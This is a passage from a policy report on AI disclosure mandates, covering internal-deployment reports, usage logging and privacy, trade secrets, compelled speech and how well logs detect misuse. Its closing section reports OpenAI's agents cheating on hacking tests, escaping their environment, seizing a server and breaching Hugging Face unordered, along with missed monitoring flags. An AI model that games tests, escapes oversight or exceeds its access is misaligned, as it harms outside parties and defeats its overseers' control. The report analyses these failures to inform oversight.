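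The reports still have some value, because an official who reads every quarter that a company is handing more of its research to an unreleased model at least knows where to look. But Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information about internal systems to oversee them, and only oversight could compel companies to provide it. They point to the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal bill that would let officials demand a company's code, data and model weights. Officials would first have to know which company to ask, and they would have no reason to ask about a system used only inside a company.

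### Proposals for fuller reports

According to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Kwon and Casper favour both regular reports on internal models and incident reports. Kwon and Casper add drug trials to the precedents for oversight before a product goes on sale, because regulators see trial plans and results before and during testing. They also argue that one checkpoint will never be enough for an internal AI system. Such a system can call on other AI systems and change the code they depend on, so the danger may come from the combination, and an inspector who examined each part separately could miss it.

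Charnock and colleagues are more specific about what a report should contain. They note that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code specifies which facts about internal use a company should disclose, and they offer questions in four categories. These are some of them, in shortened form:

| Category | Sample questions |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How are the internal models related to the released ones? What share of the computing for running models inside the company goes to them? |
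| Usage | What kinds of task do they perform? Do they work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? |
| Safety mitigations | What safeguards are in place, such as monitoring or logs of interactions? How has the company tried to defeat them? |
| Governance | Which uses does the company prohibit? Roughly how many employees have access, and how senior are they? |

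Most writers define an internal model as one that only the developer can use. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can buy the same model. Under their definition, a company could not end its duty to report on a model just by putting it on sale.

Companies have reasons to resist such questions. A company that disclosed moving much of its computing to internal research would reveal its strategy to rivals, who might feel they had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would therefore publish only general summaries and give the details to regulators, or to outside experts who sign confidentiality agreements. They admit that this could still embarrass a company, because a regulator may dislike what it reads. That risk seems acceptable, because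 a report that could never embarrass anyone would not be much use.

The question about human review would help most against a hidden loyalty. If the share of training changes checked by a person fell from 90% to 5%, a regulator would have good reason to ask why. The questions about access would show how many people could misuse a model. But the answers to the sample questions are totals and categories, which do not connect a task to the person who ordered it. A company could truthfully report that 40 senior employees use an unreleased model for AI research, whether or not one of them was planning to misuse it.

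The guide by Maheshwari and colleagues comes closer to covering the people who direct AI. It sets out one form of risk report that would satisfy California, New York and the EU, which should appeal to companies that would otherwise write three. A developer would produce a new report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, so a model like Mythos Preview could not go unreported between quarterly summaries. The report would cover AI that misbehaves on its own and insiders who misuse it. For each threat, the company would assess means, motive and opportunity. The findings about insiders would mainly go to regulators in confidence, while the public would get a summary of the rest.

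Treating staff as a possible source of danger is an advance on the current laws. But the guide is mainly for developers' own evaluation and safety teams, who would write the reports. Such a team can be frank about a disgruntled engineer or a foreign spy, but it probably wouldn't assess the motives of the chief executive who will approve the final draft. A regulator who wanted to know about the chief executive would need facts that don't depend on the team's willingness to report them, such as the usage and computing records that Forethought wants companies to disclose.

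## The case that usage records endanger the people they describe

A log that covered everyone would record a plotting chief executive's instructions, but also the questions of people with no power. Civil-liberties groups base their case on those people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American nonprofit that campaigns for privacy and free expression online, gives "how to get abortion pills" and "how to escape an abusive relationship" as examples of what people type into chatbots. It compares a chat thread to a handwritten diary and wants companies to store less of what users write.

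EFF was writing about police demands for chats, but its objection also applies to Forethought's plan to log AI use as a defence against coups. A law that made AI companies log every request would create the kind of store that EFF wants them to avoid.

Such a log would be more revealing than phone records, which list who called whom and for how long. A chat log contains the conversation itself, and often the user's documents and photos. King and Saade (2026) point out in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* that chatbots imitate human conversation and flatter their users, which encourages people to confide in them. They think people may reveal far more about their emotions to a chatbot than their search history would show. Users also disclose things about other people, who never agreed to any terms of service.

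Civil-liberties critics predict that governments and litigants will demand the records, thieves will steal them, and people who fear either outcome will stop asking sensitive questions.

### Warrants and the third-party doctrine

American investigators already ask for people's conversations with AI. Stanford CIS (2025), a centre that studies internet law, describes an undercover federal agent who talked with the administrator of several child-abuse sites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and repeated some of the prompts. The government then obtained a warrant for OpenAI's information about whoever had typed them, including that person's other conversations.

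EFF objects to "reverse" warrants, in which police start with a phrase or a place and ask a company for everyone who matches, but not to warrants that name a particular target and rest on good evidence. Police have used reverse warrants to find people who typed certain words into a search engine. With a full log of AI use, a prosecutor in a state that bans abortion could use one to identify everyone who had asked a chatbot about abortion pills.

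The volume of messages used to give people some protection, because no police force could read a billion of them. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, told a congressional subcommittee on EFF's behalf that AI removes this limit. It can combine scattered data into a profile of someone's politics, religion and health. Chat logs would make this even easier, since users often disclose these details in them.

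The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires the police to get a warrant. But in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), a case about a list of dialled phone numbers, the Supreme Court held that people can't expect privacy in what they voluntarily give a third party. Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026) quotes this rule, which lawyers call the third-party doctrine. Read literally, the doctrine would cover every prompt anyone has sent to an AI company.

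The Court has since narrowed the doctrine twice. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conduct a search when they get days or months of a suspect's location data from a phone company. In June 2026, it extended this to a few hours of data held by Google in *Chatrie v. United States* (UNC School of Government, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). Police had found a bank robber by asking Google which phones were near the crime. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a 6–3 majority that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was reasonable back to a lower court.

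*Chatrie* was about location, but asking a chatbot a question is also an ordinary use of a phone, and what people write in a chat is usually more private than where they are. EFF maintains that the Constitution already requires a warrant for chats. A log that held only metadata would have weaker legal protection, because a list of accounts and times is much more like the dialled numbers in *Smith*. The police might therefore find it easiest to get the kind of log that reveals the least.

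None of this restrains private litigants, who don't need a warrant. In early December 2026, a California judge ordered the release of ChatGPT's conversations with the person who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI. The records may help injured people hold a powerful company to account, as supporters of logging hope, but the same legal route can also expose people who aren't suspected of anything.

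### The New York Times and 20 million chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, claiming that the company had copied millions of its articles to train its models. Other publishers sued too. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their work for users, and in January 2025 they complained to the court that OpenAI was deleting the evidence.

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. EFF said the order went far beyond what the case needed, and that ChatGPT's more than 300 million users were sending it over a billion messages a day. Judge Wang soon refused to narrow the order, and District Judge Sidney Stein kept it in force in June. In effect, a copyright suit had created a mandatory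 log of ordinary people's AI use that no legislature had voted for. By October, the court had lifted the duty to keep saving new chats, according to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, a summary by the law firm Duane Morris.

The parties next fought over how many chats the publishers could see. The Times first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The publishers later asked for a sample of 120 million and accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Judge Wang rejected this offer on November 7 and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed. She found that removing those details, along with the court's existing orders, protected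 users well enough, Law360 reported.

In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI replied that courts don't let someone who sues Google look through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) complained that nobody had asked or even notified the users. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that Judge Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026, saying that Judge Wang had adequately weighed users' privacy against the chats' relevance.

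One reason not to let OpenAI do the searching was that a company selecting the evidence against itself has much the same conflict of interest as a developer writing its own risk report. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, describes the chats OpenAI wanted to hand over as "cherry-picked". But the alternative the court adopted was to give the other side everything in the sample.

Removing personal details was also difficult. OpenAI delivered the chats in December 2025 after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, about a thousand per chat. Judge Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. In March she ordered the company to produce 88 million more logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*,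 2026).

In July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order, including more than a million chosen for the sample, and that it already had 78 million searchable, de-identified chats. They want the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample as evidence. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still using it in October, when it told the court that its expert had found 24 word-for-word copies in the 20 million chats. The publishers argue that OpenAI's deletions and substitutions skewed the sample. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that both sides were still waiting for a ruling on the central copyright questions at the start of November.

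If OpenAI's count is right, the court opened about 830,000 chats to the publishers' side for every copied passage. Civil libertarians can cite this as a strong example of a search out of proportion to what it found. But in its long public attack on the order, OpenAI doesn't identify any user whom the disclosure has harmed. That is some evidence that the redactions and access controls worked, though users are unlikely to complain if they don't know that a lawyer has read their chats.

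### Theft and exposure

Chats can reach people the users didn't expect to read them, even without a court order or a theft. ChatGPT conversations have appeared in Google search results, according to *OpenAI slams court order*, a news report from November 2025. Two users have since sued OpenAI, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

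A mandatory log would make theft more damaging because more data would be stored, and for longer. If a regulator or auditor received a copy, attackers could steal it from there too. Guariglia also notes that recent AI has greatly reduced the skill needed to find flaws in software, so the log would have to withstand more capable attackers than older databases did. Removing names gives only partial protection because a chat that mentions a rare illness, a small town and an employer may still identify the person who wrote it.

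Deletion is the surest defence, since nobody can steal a record that no longer exists. OpenAI has said that it plans to encrypt ChatGPT messages on the user's device. Depending on the design, that could prevent thieves and OpenAI's staff from reading the messages, but it could also prevent auditors from reading them. A law that required readable logs of every chat might force companies to give up these protections.

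### Self-censorship

EFF predicts that without privacy protections, people would hold back from using AI to learn, express themselves and seek help. For example, someone who wants to know how to stay safe at a protest gains a little from a chatbot's answer but could lose a lot if the police read the question. They may decide not to ask, even if the police would never read it.

Fear of a breach or warrant is enough to cause this harm, so safeguards that the public doesn't know about won't prevent it. EFF also offers less evidence for this harm than for the others, and gives no figures on how many people have changed what they ask. ChatGPT's growth suggests that the preservation order didn't drive users away in large numbers. EFF put ChatGPT's users at more than 300 million when the order was in force, and OpenAI now says that over a billion people use its models each week.

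But those totals can't show whether people changed what they ask. People might keep using a chatbot for recipes and stop asking it about abortion, and growth in new users could hide the change. A better test would take people who were already using ChatGPT and compare the share of their questions about health, law and politics before and after the order became widely known. A jump in temporary chats would be another sign. OpenAI is well placed to run both tests, although it would have to analyse private chats.

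Self-censorship is also awkward for supporters of logging because it works the same way as the deterrence they want. Forethought hopes that an executive who knows the log exists will never start a secret project. But a log of everyone's use that deters the executive also risks deterring a frightened patient from asking about a symptom.

### Limiting the duty to powerful users

The transparency duty could cover only a developer's internal use of its models and high-stakes deployments, such as military work. That would allow oversight of a chief executive without logging the public. Much of what Forethought wants to log is internal use, and the state laws on regular reports deal with the developer's own models. Consumer chats could stay under their current deletion rules or get stricter ones.

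Supporters can add that companies already keep many of the records that civil libertarians fear. King and Saade report that six large American developers use customers' chats for training by default, and that many developers appear to store them indefinitely. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said of OpenAI's fight with the Times that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025)). OpenAI defended users' privacy against the publishers, but when a user sued it over privacy, it argued that she had agreed to terms that let it disclose prompts to third parties (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026)).

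This second point is weaker than the first. Existing logs may be a reason to make companies keep less, as EFF wants, rather than more. Companies also delete many business records after about 30 days, so requiring them to keep those records for years would be a substantial change.

Limiting the duty would stop the law from adding to the ordinary people's chats that warrants and lawsuits can reach, but chats that companies already keep by choice would stay within reach until the companies delete them. The logs of powerful users also describe the people they act on. If police work counted as high-stakes, the log of the officer's request for profiles of protesters would include the protesters' names, and perhaps the finished profiles. A later government or a litigant could then ask for those names. Exempting the police would protect the protesters from this risk but hide what the officer did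 to them. Keeping the request and removing the names might help, unless OpenAI's 19 billion redactions turn out to be typical.

A narrow duty would put far fewer people at risk of having their records stolen, but the number of serious attackers would fall much less, because each record would be worth more to a thief. A log of research on an unreleased model could reveal how to build it, and a foreign intelligence service would want that far more than a stranger's medical questions.

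The reply works best against self-censorship among the public, provided that people believe the limit will last. A legislature could widen the definition of "high-stakes" after the next attack, and a court has already overridden ChatGPT users' choice to delete their conversations. Inside AI companies, the records are partly meant to make people think twice, but they could also silence potential whistleblowers. An engineer who suspects the chief executive of wrongdoing might ask the company's own model what the whistleblower laws protect, and the log would contain the question. If the chief executive's staff can read that log, the engineer would be safer without it.

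## The case that disclosure mandates cost more than they reveal

Limiting disclosure to powerful organisations would answer much of the privacy objection, but other objections have little to do with privacy. Rivals and hackers can learn something useful from a company's report. The law requiring it may cover the wrong companies, violate the Constitution or favour the largest developers over their smaller competitors. A company could also bear all these burdens to produce a report that changes nothing.

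### Trade secrets, security and racing

Charnock and colleagues want more disclosure but acknowledge that it could reveal sensitive information. If a developer reports that it has begun training a new model, its rivals learn about a product long before its release. Describing the work internal models do could reveal how the company builds their successors. Details of the safeguards could help hackers evade them, or help a model that is already trying to do so. Publication could also speed up the race between developers.

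Charnock and colleagues would deal with most of this by adjusting the timing and detail of disclosure. A developer could tell regulators immediately which earlier models a new one is related to and tell the public shortly afterwards. It could also publish its computing use as a proportion rather than a number of chips. Companies already volunteer some facts of this kind. For example, Anthropic has said that Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive on average. That figure probably interested its rivals more than a quarterly risk summary would.

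Secrecy does not always make a system safer. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California AI bill in 2024, he asked a group of experts for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) replied that AI companies could reveal more than they do without giving up any security or competitive advantage. Companies could publish what their rivals already know and give more sensitive facts to the government at little risk, if the government kept them secure. But governments do not always keep confidential information secure. California once required charities to give its attorney general confidential lists of their largest donors, and nearly 2,000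 of those filings turned up on the attorney general's public website.

These objections therefore apply mainly to public disclosure. Rivals learn nothing from a confidential report unless it leaks. But leaks become more likely as more offices receive copies, and Forethought's plan and the FRONTIER Act both rely on several recipients.

### Thresholds that go out of date

California and New York still use the threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order, 10²⁶ training operations, to help determine which companies their disclosure laws cover. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and if its price halves every two years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2023 will cost about $12 million in 2029. By then, a law aimed at a few very large companies could cover many ordinary firms, including some whose models are far behind the frontier.

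The same training-compute threshold can miss dangerous models. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can become far more capable when it uses more computing power to work on each answer, which a training threshold doesn't count.

A more basic problem is that training thresholds identify the companies that make AI models, not who directs them. An army or a bank that runs thousands of copies of someone else's model owes no report because it has trained nothing. A threshold for the computing an organisation uses to run models would catch the army, but also a large and harmless customer-service operation.

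Bommasani and colleagues accept that thresholds are often imperfect but think laws need them. They advise legislators to state what a threshold is for, and to be ready to replace the measure as well as update the number. California's yearly review of its definitions could do some of this. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, the European Union sets lower thresholds than the American ones and can also designate a smaller model that poses a systemic risk. That keeps the list of covered models current, but officials could use this power against a company that had annoyed the government.

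Confidentiality does nothing to answer this objection. A secret report from the wrong company is still a report from the wrong company.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are more lenient when a law makes a business state facts about its products. Bommasani and colleagues say that courts are more likely to uphold such a law if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the duty to disclose it is not "unduly burdensome".

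*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows how a transparency law can fail this test. California had required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they moderated such content. X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, sued, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because a company can't define hate speech without taking a position on a political controversy. The court suggested that California could inform users less intrusively, for example by requiring a company to disclose whether it moderated a category but not how it defined it. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce the provisions.

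Another Musk company, xAI, is now testing how broadly that ruling applies. In December 2025 it sued over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must address twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a legal guide. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, xAI argues that the law compels speech, takes its property without compensation and is too vague.

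Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continued, PPC Land (2026) reported. Mondaq, which publishes commentary by lawyers, cautions that Bernal did not uphold the law. The judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. On appeal, California called the required facts "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, took California's side. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that laws which give people accurate information about products deserve a relaxed standard of review. On November 18, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's decision, and the court had not published a ruling by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI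 companies to reveal their training data?*

A decision about training data would not settle whether a state can demand reports on who uses AI, but the same court's recent ruling on California's climate laws may indicate how judges would approach that question. The court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked required reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Companies can measure the first group fairly directly, while the second involves more estimates and predictions. If judges treated AI the same way, a requirement to report how many employees have access to an unreleased model would be more likely to survive than a requirement to write an assessment of catastrophic risk. The speech objection would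 then be stronger against the current state laws than against a requirement simply to report use.

The First Amendment objection applies mostly to public statements, but confidential reports can raise it too. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand for charities' donor lists to protect donors' freedom of association, even though only the attorney general was supposed to see the lists. An advocacy group might make a similar argument if an AI company had to tell the government which campaigns the group was running with the company's model.

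### Rules that suit the largest companies

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block the training or release of a model. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders get the rules written in their own favour. He argued that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

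A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue than of a large one's. If compliance cost every developer $2 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it, and a company with $10 million would spend 20%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

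But Sacks was attacking a plan that includes audits and a power to stop training, and a reporting duty alone costs much less. Bommasani and colleagues observe that companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own purposes. The small company in the example would also fall far below the revenue threshold for regular reports in California and New York. This is the best reply to Sacks, but exempting startups also leaves some smaller models out of the reports. VandeHei and Allen write that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

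Other replies are weaker. Fortune's (2026) headline reply to an earlier version of Sacks's charge was that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation, but an industry can thrive while its small firms disappear. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether Sacks was being hypocritical, since he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology interests. He may have been, but fixed costs would still weigh more heavily on small firms.

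Companies seem to have influenced the state laws, mostly by weakening them. CSIS found that the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside audits, but that requirement met fierce opposition and was removed before the governor signed the act. California added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. While legislators were debating these bills, Anthropic published its own model for a transparency law, which also covered only the largest developers. This is a kind of regulatory capture, but it produced reports that few people check rather than rules that shut out startups.

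So a person can share Sacks's suspicion and still want stronger rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. On this view, the remedy for capture is a regulator that can overrule the companies, and it would need more information from them.

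### Resilience before disclosure

A milder challenge comes from researchers who would put their main effort elsewhere. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, for example by fixing software flaws before attackers find them. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, in which case reports from a few developers would cover only a limited part of the danger.

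The three support transparency, and their disagreement with the advocates of disclosure is mostly about how much it can achieve. Their essay calls for more evidence about AI's progress and effects, some of which only the developers have. Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California report, which took no side on particular bills but made greater transparency one of its principles. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already treated reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Later in 2025 they wrote a joint statement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, who expect AI to transform the world within a decade. An abstract of *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) lists enforced transparency for developers and independent audits among the measures both camps support.

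### When disclosure changes behaviour

Older research on transparency gives some reason for modest expectations. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared policies that try to change organisations' behaviour by making them publish information. For such a policy to work, people must receive the information when they are making a decision, understand it and have a reason to act on it. The organisation must then notice their reaction and find it worthwhile to improve. If any step fails, even accurate information may have no effect.

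Restaurant hygiene grades became the standard example of successful disclosure. Los Angeles County began making restaurants post a letter grade in their windows in 1998, and an early study credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. But in 2019 Daniel Ho, later an adviser on the California report, and two colleagues found the same fall in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A huge salmonella outbreak had raised admissions across Southern California before the grades were introduced. So even this simple form of disclosure may have done less for public health than its supporters believed.

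A quarterly summary of AI risk is much harder to use than a letter grade. The official who receives it needs to understand AI research, have some power over the company, and have time to review the summary. Bommasani and colleagues mention an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits would probably be far larger. They recommend starting with a narrow definition of what companies must report, because broad definitions elsewhere have made the important cases hard to find.

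Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make a related criticism in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), an essay on the limits of using transparency to hold algorithms accountable. They argue that disclosure achieves little if nobody who sees a problem has the power to act on it, and that an organisation can hide an important fact by releasing it among many trivial ones. For example, an AI company could comply with a broad logging law by sending a small agency the logs of a billion requests, far more than the agency could review.

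Bommasani and colleagues reply that public disclosure makes accountability much more likely, because journalists, academics and campaigners can examine what a company says and press officials to respond. They also want governments to plan in advance how to analyse the information and act on it. However, public disclosure conflicts with the usual answer to the trade-secret objection, which is to keep reports confidential. Confidentiality protects a company's secrets by excluding most of the people who might have used the report against it. The few officials who can read the report would need enough expertise and authority to make up for the lack of public scrutiny.

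Disclosure can affect behavior before anyone reads it. Charnock and colleagues cite a finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. An AI company's staff might take more care with a project they know will appear in a report, though this effect may fade if they learn that nobody reads the reports.

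## Would misuse be recognised in the records?

A usage log can expose a plot only if its readers can tell the plot from ordinary work. Forethought expects AI to help people seize power by planning political strategy, producing propaganda and finding legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. But campaign managers routinely ask for help with strategy and persuasion, and a constitutional lawyer may look for the same weaknesses to fix them.

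Security work raises the same problem. A tester hired to break into a bank's systems types much the same requests as a thief. Only the tester has a contract with the bank, and the model's provider may never have seen it. A log records what people asked for but seldom why, and users can lie about their reasons.

A user can also divide a plan into requests that each look harmless. An official could ask on Monday which laws govern a state of emergency, ask on Thursday which army units are near the capital, and request a draft of a reassuring television address a month later. OpenAI (2025) says it examines patterns in what a suspect does rather than isolated exchanges. But one company's records may not contain the whole pattern. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that people who misuse AI rarely use only one platform, and may use different AI models at different stages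 of their work.

### False alarms

Nobody can read every session on a popular service, so software has to pick out the suspicious ones. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the sessions that involve misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. The table applies these rates to a day's use of a public service and of a restricted deployment, such as a model that only a developer's researchers can use.

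| | Public service | Restricted deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Sessions that involve misuse | 100 | 10 |
| Misuses flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Innocent sessions flagged | about 10,000 | about 50 |
| Share of flags that are real | 0.9% | 15% |

On the public service, about 90 of 10,090 flags are actual misuse. If each flag took ten minutes to check, the company would need about 210 people working eight-hour days. In the restricted deployment, 9 of about 59 flags are real, and two people could check them all. The share of real flags is higher there because misuse is 20 times as common, while the monitor is equally accurate in both places. For half the flags on the public service to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one innocent session in 1,000 to about one in 110,000.

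The figure for the restricted deployment is probably too optimistic, because its users routinely make legitimate but sensitive requests that look more like misuse. If the false-alarm rate there rose to 1%, only 9 of about 509 flags would identify actual misuse.

Comparing each person's sessions can help a great deal. Suppose the 10 million sessions come from a million people with ten sessions each, and ten of those people commit all 100 misuses. If the company investigates only people with at least two flagged sessions, it will almost certainly catch all ten and wrongly suspect about 45 others. This assumes that false alarms fall at random, but a professional security tester probably sets off the monitor repeatedly. The company must also keep the sessions long enough to compare them and know which ones belong to the same person. Tools such as Anthropic's Clio, which groups similar conversations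 without showing staff the text, might find some patterns with less intrusion.

### Reviewing a sample

A company could also have reviewers read a random sample of sessions, including those the monitor did not flag. If they read 5% of sessions and recognise 90% of the misuse they read, their chance of catching a given instance of misuse is 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%.

Someone who misuses the model 50 times is much more likely to be caught. The chance that reviewers miss all 50 is 0.955 to the power of 50, or about 10%, so they will catch at least one about 90% of the time. On average, they first catch the user at about the 22nd misuse. But these figures apply only if reviewers can recognise misuse from a single session. If a plan consists of 50 innocent-looking pieces, a reviewer who reads them one at a time could miss them all.

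These figures support logging a few high-stakes deployments closely rather than logging everyone. In a small deployment, software can check every session and people can check every flag. On a public service, the same method would mostly flag innocent people. Logs of a public service are more useful to an investigator who already has a suspect's name, because they need to search only that person's records.

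Logs offer little protection when a single answer is enough to cause harm, such as a working recipe for a nerve agent. A 5% sample would miss the request more than 95% of the time, and even a perfect review would come too late. The model has to refuse such a request, or a second person has to approve it first. The log can still help identify who asked.

### Russian and Iranian influence operations

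Real cases give some idea of what reviewers can find. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two covert influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose operators had used ChatGPT.

The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT for office work. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they used it to write reports to their superiors about what they had done, and generating fake material was a minority of the work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content. A monitor that looked only for propaganda could have missed most of this activity.

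The reports described a think tank called the Social Research Center, whose staff in Latin America apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. OpenAI inferred that the operators controlled the center because they discussed its wages, hiring and firing (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). Metadata would have shown only that some accounts connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, and produced a lot of text.

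The operators also lied to their bosses by taking credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI had to compare their claims with press reports and official statements. In one case, they said they had posed as a regional education office in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. Matching stories did appear in the Peruvian and Polish press.

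OpenAI's findings reached the public late. The Russian group's fakes were circulating in March and May 2026, although OpenAI may have closed the accounts well before its October report. The Iranian operators used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles. The earliest article OpenAI found dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

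The full text of the chats led OpenAI to the staff, but not to whoever gave the orders. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that logs will reveal a principal. OpenAI found signs of a link between the Russian group and Politology, a reported successor to the influence operations of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, but named no government agency. It thought the Iranian campaign looked like the work of a commercial contractor, but couldn't identify it.

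OpenAI was also lucky that the Russians were careless. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) covers a similar case, which OpenAI described in February 2026. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about a much larger campaign. A more careful plotter would write the reports without ChatGPT. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, but nobody knows how many it missed, so we can't tell from these cases whether real reviewers come near the 90% detection rate in the calculations.

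### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being ordered to. OpenAI had given them a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym, and they broke out of the test environment while trying to cheat. We can learn little from the case about how to spot a bad principal, but it is a demanding test of whether people can recognise misconduct in a huge log.

Staff saw parts of the agents' activity early, according to OpenAI's technical report. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the alert to agents that were using the message board and moving through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

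The agents' heavy activity then crashed the server that hosted the message board. On July 5, responders found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of the server. They blocked the routes out that they knew about, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7. The agents soon found another route and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until July 20, a week after the attack ended. Anthropic took about five months to notice the first of its model's false visa applications.

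The calculations above count a flag on real misuse as a success, but in June OpenAI's staff received a correct flag and let the test continue. They might have judged the flag differently if they had known about the sightings in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signals.

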